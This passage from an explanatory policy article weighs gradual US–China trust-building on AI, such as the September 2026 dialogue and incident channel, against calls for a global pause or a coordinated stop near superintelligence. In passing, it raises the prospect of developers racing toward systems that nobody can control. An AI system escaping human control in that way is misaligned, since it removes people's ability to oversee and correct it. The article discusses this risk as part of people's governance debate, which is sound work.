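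Kokotajlo prefers the example of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly without trusting each other. He mentions that the Soviet Union was then spying on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. A hawk could use the same example, because although the alliance defeated Germany, the stolen secrets helped Moscow build its own bomb. The allies also had a visible common enemy, whereas Washington and Beijing have not agreed that superintelligence is a threat.

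### Are the small steps the naive ones?

Researchers at the AI Futures Project think the charge of naivety applies to most AI policy proposals, which stop looking plausible once someone writes out, year by year, how they would succeed. Astral Codex Ten similarly dismisses suggestions to regulate a little more or a little less, arguing that events may move too fast and that nobody knows what the rules are for.

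The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 fit that description, since neither limits what companies may train. Even if both worked perfectly, developers in the two countries could still race towards systems that nobody can control.

The strongest part of this argument is about timing. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about two years away. Building trust in ten three-month steps would take two and a half years, even if no crisis interrupted it. On his forecast, a gradual approach that began now would probably arrive too late to limit the most dangerous systems. That approach is more reasonable for someone who expects full automation in the 2030s.

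But steps too small to stop the race can still be worth taking, such as a warning that prevents retaliation after an accident. It would be naive to treat the channel as progress towards a slowdown when nobody has planned the steps in between. Kimmel hopes that easy exchanges of information will "ratchet up" into deeper cooperation, but offers no mechanism beyond working groups and political support.

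The two camps want many of the same next steps. Kokotajlo's short-term list includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and building governments' knowledge of AI, and he urges engineers to develop verification devices. Friedman wants verification research and stronger regulators at home, followed by narrow, reversible obligations. Governments would need most of these measures for a large deal and would benefit from many of them without one.

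Plan A and *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) differ over the American lead. Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but also to prepare for failing to get one. If there is no pause, Alexander wants the most safety-minded companies to stop together when they are close to building superintelligence and use their lead over everyone else to make it safe. A longer lead would give them more time. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, so a government that tried it and saw it fail would have used up much of the time that Alexander's fallback needs. But a government that protected the lead in case talks failed would give Beijing more reason to think that a pause was meant to hold China back.
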